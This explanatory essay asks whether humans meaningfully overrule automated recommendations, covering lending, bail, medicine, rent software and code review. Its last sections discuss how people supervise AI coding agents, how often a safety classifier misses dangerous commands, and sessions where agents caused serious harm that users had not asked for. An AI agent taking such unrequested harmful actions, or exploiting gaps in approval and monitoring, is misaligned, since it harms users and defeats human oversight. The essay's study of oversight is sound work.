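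Suppose software approves 1,000 loan applicants and an underwriter refuses 100 of them. The lender makes the other 900 loans, and 36 of those borrowers default. Each borrower who repays earns the lender $1,000, and each default costs it $5,000. The underwriter may be good at spotting risk or may be refusing people at random.

| | Underwriter who spots risk | Underwriter who refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
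| Defaults among the 900 loans made | 36 | 36 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 20 | 4 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 80 | 96 |
| Effect of the refusals on profit | +$20,000 | −$76,000 |

The lender can see only the first row, which is the same for both underwriters. To tell the underwriters apart, researchers need to compare similar applicants who went through different kinds of review. The simplest way is to randomly assign applications to each kind of review.

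### Underwriters against an algorithm

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced software that could decide loan applications without a person. Each application had an even chance of going to the software or to a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared the results. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

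The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent. The algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2 per cent. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8 per cent. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The algorithm charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average, so its advantage came from pricing as well as from choosing borrowers.

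The human underwriters and the automated system performed about equally on safe, simple loans. The underwriters did worse on risky loans and on complex ones, where default was hard to predict from the data. Many people would expect human judgement to help most with these loans.

One possible reason is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. Another is that the underwriters had an incentive to approve bad loans. Car dealers send each application to several competing lenders, and this lender's underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. The lender charged risky borrowers a higher interest rate if they borrowed more than 125 per cent of the car's value. An underwriter could therefore offer a more competitive rate on a loan just below that limit, and Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' loans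 just below it went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the algorithm's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than that of the underwriters' loans.

Indarte (2021), in conference comments that share the study's title, *Rise of the Machines*, asked whether complex loans were easier to manipulate. If so, the underwriters' poor results on those loans would be further evidence of bad incentives and weaker evidence about human ability. The distinction matters because a lender can change how it pays its underwriters.

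Random assignment gave both sides a similar mix of applicants, which removes much of the problem of unseen outcomes, but not all of it, because the profit figures are averages for loans that the lender made. A method that earns 10 per cent more on each loan but makes 20 per cent fewer loans brings in less overall. Indarte also wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, partly to confirm that the assignment had been random.

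The experiment compared underwriters with an algorithm but did not have them review its recommendations, so it did not test whether human overrides improve decisions. Someone who does worse than an algorithm over 1,000 cases might still improve on its results by overruling it in 20 cases where it is wrong.

### Car loans after the pandemic began

An algorithm trained on past loans may make bad decisions when conditions change. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail*, using the COVID-19 pandemic. American lenders that package car loans into securities must report, for each loan, whether software or a person made the underwriting decision. Khoei analysed about 4.5 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

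Lenders differed widely in how much they automated. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while Fifth Third Bank used only people. Most of the others, including Toyota and Honda, used both. Even carmaker-owned lenders with similar customers made different choices. Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half its loans by hand, while GM's relied much more on software. The overall share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, so competition did not push these lenders towards a single method in that period.

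Lenders do not choose at random which applications to send to a person, so simply comparing those loans with automated ones would be misleading. Khoei instead compared 179,968 Nissan and Volkswagen loans to borrowers whose credit scores were within 20 points of a cutoff where the chance of an automated decision jumped. At Nissan, it jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision.

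Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. For loans made after it began, Khoei estimates that automated underwriting, compared with human underwriting, raised the chance of default by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months.

These numbers are surprisingly large, since only 2.7 per cent of all the loans near the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months. The reason is that they describe only the few loans whose underwriting method depended on the cutoff. In the combined sample, crossing a cutoff changed the method for about 8.5 per cent of loans before the pandemic and 5.6 per cent afterwards. If, for example, 10,000 loans from the later period just above a cutoff had 80 more defaults than one would expect from the loans just below, the default rate across all 10,000 would be only 0.8 points higher than expected.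 But if the cutoff changed the method for just 560 of those loans, and automation caused all 80 extra defaults, it raised the default rate among the 560 by 14.3 points.

The estimates therefore don't apply to the average car loan, or to borrowers whose scores are far from the cutoffs. Dividing by such a small share also magnifies any error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 36-month estimate runs from roughly 2.5 to 26 points, and the 12-month estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

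A more serious problem is that defaults fell sharply on both sides of the cutoffs. Khoei's averages imply that the share of loans defaulting within 24 months fell from about 2.1 per cent before the pandemic to about 0.6 per cent afterwards. Before the pandemic the rate was 2.5 per cent below the cutoffs and 1.8 per cent above them, a gap of 0.7 points. If defaults then fell by the same proportion on both sides, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.2 points, even if software and people were still equally good at choosing borrowers. Khoei adjusts for credit scores but assumes that the relationship between score and default stayed the same, so the analysis could attribute this 0.5-point change to automation. Dividing 0.5 points by 5.6 per cent gives about 9 points, almost exactly the published estimate. This calculation uses rounded averages and cannot prove that the effect is false, but it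 offers an explanation unrelated to the quality of human judgement.

Khoei also compared whole lenders. After the pandemic began, default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points at 12, 24 and 36 months relative to lenders that used both methods. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or small down payments. These estimates cover far more borrowers and their size is more believable, but they have a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 5.2 per cent of loans from the mixed lenders defaulted within 24 months, compared with 1.3 per cent at the fully automated ones. If both rates then fell by the same proportion, the mixed lenders' rate would fall by more percentage points, and the automated lenders would appear to have done worse. Khoei's controls for credit score and income would remove only part of this difference.

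Khoei's explanation is that underwriters noticed what the models could not detect, namely that payment relief and government aid had inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off. Near the cutoffs, underwriters did make smaller loans relative to the car's value than the software did. The gap in defaults later narrowed, perhaps because lenders had retrained their models on newer data. The explanation is plausible, but Khoei did not observe the underwriters' reasoning. The data also contain only loans that lenders made, so they omit good applicants who were turned away. An underwriter who became more cautious with everyone would have fewer defaults without being any better at telling good applicants from bad ones.

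Lenders that wanted more human review had few people to do it. Their underwriters were already busy, the industry was short of staff, and new recruits needed time to develop judgement. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters. Khoei says that mixed lenders still shifted 2.6 per cent of their loans to human underwriters, but the regression behind this figure seems to show that those lenders automated more. Near the cutoffs at Nissan and Volkswagen, software decided 28 per cent of loans before the pandemic and 34 per cent over the whole period.

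### People who start from the recommendation

Other studies come closer to testing overrides, because the people in them saw a recommendation and could depart from it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit. Credit2B, a credit-scoring company, recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

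Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 per cent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The whole improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

This setting has an advantage over ordinary lending. The suppliers mostly raised or lowered credit limits and seldom refused credit outright, so the researchers could still see how most of the customers paid. But the suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, as some of them had before the experiment. The result is evidence about giving people somewhat more discretion, and it covers a very short period. (Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.)

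Customers who bought from many competing suppliers paid later when suppliers had the slider, but orders rose by 68 per cent more at those suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that the suppliers accepted more risk in exchange for sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so judging overrides by late payments alone could make a profitable decision look like a bad one.

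Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report another field experiment in which people reviewed an algorithm's recommendations on loan applications. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Decisions got worse when reviewers disagreed with the algorithm too often.

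Reviewers made their best corrections when the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent, for instance when it recommended refusing an applicant but listed mostly favourable facts about her. Only some reviewers could see these reasons. Seeing them did not make reviewers disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. It also reduced the number of good applicants refused, without a significant increase in bad loans.

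Loan officers at a Chinese lender to small businesses decided every application until 2020, and from 2021 a model made all the decisions. In mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back. The model now makes a recommendation, and an officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge enough to cover very high risks, and that competition was pushing it towards customers who were harder to judge from data alone. The company hired experienced officers from other financial institutions, which it could not have done if every lender had stopped employing them.

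It is less clear that the officers improved decisions. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that officers added to profit on average, but their detailed results are less favourable. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 13,377 yuan on the model's. The officers did better than the model on 52 per cent of loans, but some of their decisions were very costly.

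Even this comparison is shaky. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these loans, but it still suggested terms for them. The researchers estimated what the company would have earned by lending on those terms, although it would have earned nothing if it had followed the model and refused. The study also leaves out every application the officers turned down. It is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse, and less useful for deciding whether the company should employ them.

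### Information the model lacks

In the Chinese study, officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts the model lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with his father's payments. American mortgage lending offers similar evidence on a much larger scale. In *Credit Without Proximity*, Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026) compared applications handled by loan officers in the borrower's own county with those handled elsewhere. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications*, the rejection rate for home purchases was 3.6 per cent with a local officer and 5.6 per cent with a remote one. For refinancing, the rates were 11.5 and 16.5 per cent.

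Much of this difference reflects different applicants and lenders. Other things being equal, a local officer raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 for refinancing. The extra approvals did not raise the default rate, which helps with the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose remote officers approve 900 of 1,000 applicants, local officers approve 930 of 1,000 similar ones, and 2 per cent of each group's loans default. The 30 extra loans add less than one default, so those borrowers must have been about as safe as the rest, and the remote officers were wrong to turn such people away.

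Credit scores, debts and other standard facts explained less of the local officers' decisions, which suggests that the officers also used other information. A local officer might know, for example, that a large employer in the area hires long-term contractors, whose income looks unstable on paper. The local officers' advantage was greatest for borrowers who looked risky.

This finding seems to contradict the car-loan experiment, where people did worst with risky borrowers. The results may differ because local loan officers know more about applicants. A car lender's underwriter has little information beyond the dealer's file, while a local loan officer may know the applicant's employer and neighbourhood. But Jiang and colleagues compared people with other people, and most applications in both groups had also gone through automated underwriting. Their study is evidence that local knowledge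 has value, but it does not show that a local officer would make better decisions than an algorithm.

Studies outside credit also find that extra information helps. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the sales forecasts that fed into the chain's ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average. The adjustments helped most with high-margin products and those with little sales history. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when given information about the patient's context but, on average, did not when given an AI's predictions.

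People may have useful information and still use it badly. The same *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to settle on a fixed compromise between their own forecast and the algorithm's. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 140 umbrellas, the algorithm predicts 100, and the manager always orders the average, in this case 120. That order may be too small if the manager knows about a festival that the algorithm has no data on, and too large if the manager has only a hunch. Telling people which facts the algorithm had considered helped them judge when their own information was new.

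### Reviewers' incentives and skill

The Chinese lender's officers made decisions that added less to profit when they had reasons to approve a loan besides its quality, either because the borrower came from their home town or because they were under pressure to catch up with colleagues who had approved more loans. They also did worse at busy times of day and around public holidays.

In July 2024 the company began to include the default rate on officers' recent loans in their evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that after this change, conflicts of interest did less damage and the officers' extra information added more to profit, but tiredness and distrust of the model did more damage. Better incentives can improve motives without giving officers more time or attention.

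Some people are also simply better at this than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on bail. Courts face the same problem of unseen outcomes as lenders, because they never learn whether a defendant they detained would have returned for trial. Most judges who overruled the algorithm did worse than it would have done, but a minority did better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar average result for hiring in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Managers who more often hired against the results of a job test ended up with workers who left sooner. (A manager might have been looking for something other than a long stay, much as the suppliers with the slider seem to have wanted sales.)

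A uniform limit on overrides would restrain the few judges who improve decisions as well as the many who make them worse. Giving more freedom to reviewers with a good record would make more sense, particularly when they have relevant information that the model does not use. A sudden change in the economy could create many such cases at once, until developers retrain the model. Reviewers would still need to know how the change affected particular applicants, because if they acted on a general feeling that times are bad, they would refuse good borrowers along with bad ones.

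To find out which reviewers deserve that freedom, a lender would have to know whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. It could lend to a random tenth of the applicants whom the system recommends approving but its underwriters want to refuse, and see how many repay. Some of those loans would lose money, but the lender would learn whether its underwriters' refusals were any better than chance.

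## Why people stop overruling automated recommendations

A lender could run that experiment and learn that its underwriters' overrides are valuable. It would then need them to keep overriding the software when necessary, year after year, even though the software gets most files right. People can stop using a power they still formally have, without any manager deciding to take it away. If Carol's lender cut her time per file and began to question her overrides, she would end up in the same position as Dan, the clerk with three minutes per file, even though her job description had not changed.

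### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may check less once a system has made a recommendation. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, cites a 1999 flight simulation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, according to the post, while people without an aid missed 3 per cent.

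The gap is large, but it applies only to problems the aid fails to flag. Suppose 100 problems occur, the aid flags 95 of them, and people respond to every alarm. They then miss 41 per cent of the other five, or about two problems, compared with three for people who have no aid. If the aid flags only 90, they miss about four. A less vigilant reviewer with a reliable aid can therefore miss fewer problems overall than a reviewer without one. But human override is meant to catch the aid's failures, and the reviewer who relies on the aid is much less likely to catch them.

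### Unequal blame

An employee may also notice an error and decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble. Let q be the chance, in the employee's opinion, that a recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation costs the employee f in blame, overruling a right one costs o, and overruling always takes e in extra work. An employee who cares only about these costs will overrule the system if

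qf > (1 − q)o + e, which is the same as q > (o + e)/(f + o).

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | f | o | e | Employee overrules if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra work | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, written justification | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Little blame for following | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| Little blame for following, written justification | 2 | 10 | 2 | Never |
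| Little blame for overruling | 10 | 2 | 0 | 17% |

Requiring a written justification discourages overrides only modestly when employees are blamed equally for a bad override and for following a bad recommendation. When following a bad recommendation has almost no consequences for the employee, the same requirement is enough to stop overrides altogether, even by someone who is certain that the system is wrong. Real employees also want to make good decisions, so they would need less certainty to override than this reasoning implies.

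The US government has accused RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, of making its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024 for helping competing landlords to align their prices. According to the department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), property managers received a recommended rent each morning for every type of flat in the building. They could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give "specific business commentary" for each rejection. They had to point to something the model could not account for, such as building work nearby, and could not simply say they preferred a different price.

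Property managers had to explain their decision only when they rejected a RealPage recommendation. A RealPage adviser read the explanation, unless the landlord had its own revenue manager whom RealPage had certified. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. One client complained that the design was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

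The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, this "auto-accept" feature allowed changes of up to 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week, so a rent of $2,000 could rise by $60 overnight without anyone looking at it. The government says RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with a limit of zero. At that setting the feature did nothing, but the landlord had accepted it in principle, and the adviser could later suggest a wider limit.

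Despite this alleged pressure, property managers often departed from the software's recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1 per cent of it. By that measure, landlords accepted only 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government argues that this measure understates the software's influence, since nearly 60 per cent of final rents were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent.

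The wider bands are weak evidence of influence, though. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040, a manager who rejects the increase and keeps the old rent is still within 2 per cent of the recommendation. A better comparison would be with how often managers would have rejected recommendations if it had taken one click, but the complaint doesn't give that figure.

RealPage has consistently denied breaking the law. It agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 and said the changes were "already made or planned", according to RISMedia (2025). The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that both sides consented without a trial and that the judgment is not an admission, so no court has tested the allegations about rejected recommendations.

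The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the terms of the settlement. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competitors, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords can still use auto-accept, but only if they turn it on themselves (CRE Daily, *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*). In May 2026 the government was defending the deal in court against criticism from a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

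Lawyers at Paul, Weiss infer from the settlement that the antitrust risk is greater when software applies a price and users cannot override it. That gives a landlord a legal reason to keep a formal override option, even if its property managers never use it.

### Workload and time per case

A reviewer with 480 minutes in a working day and 40 files can spend 12 minutes on each. With 160 files, the average falls to three minutes. If it takes ten minutes to compare an applicant's tax returns with the figures in the system, the reviewer must skip that comparison for most files, however conscientious they are. (During the pandemic, car lenders that wanted more human review faced the same limit.)

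Repetition may also wear down attention, even when each decision takes only a moment. The AI company Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which part of their behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

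The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, so people may be more careful with their own files. The decline may also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who had got through 50 requests by then may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the results when it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, a refusal rate of 17 per cent near the beginning, before anyone could be very tired, suggests that most testers were never reading the commands closely.

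### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to judge cases on their own, but they may lose that ability if they always have the system's help. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong, even though those people no longer get the practice they need to do that well.

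The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can point out possible ones on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) asked whether regular use of such a tool changes how well endoscopists do without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland introduced the tool, covering 1,443 patients in total (details from the Human-AI Coevolution catalogue entry for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

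Before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. At that rate, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so it is clearer that detection fell than by how much.

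The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Age is unlikely to explain the result, even though the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. If the detection rate were 15 per cent in younger patients, it would be about 39 per cent in older ones. The share of older patients would then have to drop by about 25 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of detection after exposure to AI were still 0.69 times what they had been before.

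Other differences are harder to rule out. Once the tool was available, endoscopists may have chosen to use it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. The remaining patients would then have had a lower adenoma detection rate even if nobody's skill had changed. The clinics may also have been busier in the later months. A study that randomly assigned the tool to some endoscopists, and then tested all of them without it, would address most of these problems.

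Even if exposure to AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma but got used to waiting for the tool to point one out, and so looked less actively when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the results and suspected overreliance was part of the cause. The difference matters to any organisation that counts on its staff to take over, because attention might recover within days of working without the tool, while skill could take months of training to rebuild.

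Some evidence suggests that automated tools do not always erode their users' skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. An AI tool could plausibly teach doctors by showing them adenomas they would have overlooked. An underwriter can learn much less from a credit score, because it does not identify the line in the bank statement that should have caused concern.

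### Loss of evidence

Reviewers who want to keep overruling a system eventually have to show that their overrides help. This can be hard in lending, for example. A reviewer who refuses a loan the system recommended can't show that it would have defaulted, because refused loans leave no repayment record, but everyone can see who approved a loan that later defaulted. Managers who look only at the visible results will tend to discourage overrides.

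Once overrides become rare, it is hard to judge whether they are sound. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a year against its software's advice and 5 per cent of them default. The margin of error on that rate is about 2 percentage points, small enough for a useful comparison with the lender's other loans. With only 50 such loans, the margin is about 6 points, and the lender can no longer tell whether its underwriters' overrides are good or poor. An underwriter who must then justify an override has no reliable record to cite.

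People who review code face a similar problem. They now often decide whether to approve changes that an AI agent wrote. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers who wrote 11,429 reviews of such changes over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. The share in which they asked for corrections fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent.

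In the same software projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so these reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' changes did not get shorter, so easier cases are an unlikely explanation. But the companies behind the main agents updated them during 2025, and reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was reliable.

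Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, mainly because reviewers also wrote fewer comments, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Some of this decline is probably due to the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. If approvals never came with comments, that rise would by itself have lowered the average to about 0.81. Reviewers do comment on some changes they approve, so the real effect must be smaller, but the published averages are not enough to distinguish it from a loss of attention.

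The study did not measure whether the approvals were right, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval rates over time alongside data on defects found later. A lender could do the same for loans its underwriters approved, but not for those they refused.

### Judges and doctors who kept overruling

Elsewhere, people have kept ignoring automated advice for years. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. Judges could still depart from the score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases.

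In the months after the change, the share of defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also observed that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

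The judges' resistance does not prove that their judgement was better. The total share of defendants released before trial, with or without bail money, rose only slightly, and more defendants missed court or committed crimes while awaiting trial. A judge who saw those results might have become more cautious for good reason. Stevenson's evidence covers the judges' decisions but not their reasons, so it is unclear whether they were reacting to experience, protecting themselves or returning to habit. It does show that a mandatory score can lose influence over officials who still make the final decision.

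*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another risk tool, criticises researchers for assuming "with no empirical basis" that officials tend to rely on such tools uncritically. The criticism is fair as a warning against applying results from flight simulators to courtrooms.

Doctors overrule software even more often. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a bad combination with another drug. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts.

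Such high rates can come from the same inattention that makes people approve everything, so they don't by themselves show strong human control. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts in a week, five of which matter, and dismisses 95. The doctor may have kept exactly the five that matter, or may have dismissed four of them along with nearly all the rest, which would not be effective override despite the 95% rate.

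Differences in the effort required help explain why judges and doctors overrule software while other people defer to it. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a treatment. Dismissing it takes a click, while following it means finding another drug or dose. RealPage allegedly let users accept a recommendation with a click but required an explanation to reject one. People in a hurry tend to do whatever is quickest, so a designer can change the override rate without changing anyone's opinion of the software.

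Judges are also more likely to be blamed for some errors than for others. If a judge follows a low risk score and the defendant commits a serious crime after release, voters may hear about it. If the judge demands bail money and the defendant stays in jail unnecessarily, few people will ever know. Stevenson and Doleac note in *Roadblock to Reform* that 29 states elect their trial judges, which gives those judges a strong incentive to avoid seeming "soft on crime". Such a judge resembles the employee in the last row of the table above, who overrules the system whenever the chance of error exceeds 17 per cent. However, the judge's incentive works in only one direction, making judges more willing to reject advice to release someone than advice to detain them.

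A mortgage lender that approves an applicant after an unfavourable recommendation takes on more legal risk when it sells the loan. Bail decisions aren't sold, so judges face no buyer who can demand compensation if one turns out badly. Judges in Kentucky had also been making these decisions before the risk score existed and continued to make every one of them, so they stayed in practice and kept their authority. An underwriting department that sees only the cases its software refers, or that has shrunk as the software improved, may lose both. Courts also don't compete for defendants as lenders compete for borrowers, so a court that ignores its risk score doesn't lose cases to a faster one.

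Deference therefore depends heavily on how an organisation arranges the work. A lender could reverse much of it by giving underwriters time and a quick way to disagree, and by blaming them equally for mistakes whether they followed or overruled the software. Lost skill would take longer to restore. The evidence from the Kentucky judges is encouraging for professionals who never stopped making decisions, but it is of little use for predicting how people who learned the job after the software arrived would behave.

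### How people supervise AI agents

Underwriters usually review one recommendation about one loan, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so its user has to decide how often to check them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people handled this choice in late 2025 and early 2026, using records from Claude Code and from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

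New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

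| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no approval of individual actions | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. A user who has to approve every action can stop one by refusing permission, and so has little need to interrupt. On this view, the fall in approvals does not show a loss of control, provided that users are still watching and able to intervene.

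Several features of the data make this less certain. The study covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred from the beginning to let the agent run. The default setting also required approval of every action, so part of the change may come from users finding a setting they already wanted.

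Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than careful monitoring. Anthropic found that 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent happened because users had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

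A user who interrupts a larger share of turns can still step in less often per minute of work if the turns are longer. In an example with invented durations, a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user 9 per cent, the new user steps in once every 20 minutes of work and the experienced user once every 33. In Anthropic's data, the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

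Agents can also prompt users to supervise them by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. This can help a user who has looked away, but only if the agent tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, because it will not stop when it is confident in a mistake.

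People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions that customers' own agents took on the simplest tasks, and in 67 per cent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the records sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, which makes it safer to correct errors afterwards. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that a user could not undo by interrupting afterwards.

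### Fewer approvals and better monitoring

By the summer of 2026, approving individual actions had become nearly automatic for many people. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure is ambiguous, like a lender's low override rate, because most commands are harmless. The experiment with the dangerous commands is much better evidence because refusing was always the right answer.

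Users had also been removing the permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. Anthropic gave the classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, and it blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and had refused only six of the commands the classifier allowed.

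The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent, so they would also have added little as a second check. If the dangerous commands resemble those that real users see, replacing individual approvals with the classifier loses very little safety and gains a great deal.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out how often the systems flagged each kind of session. For example, if they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, these rates would give 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and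 72 in auto mode.

People paid more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they found an error, but they were clearly reading them. A plan is also easier to judge than a technical command because it is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts.

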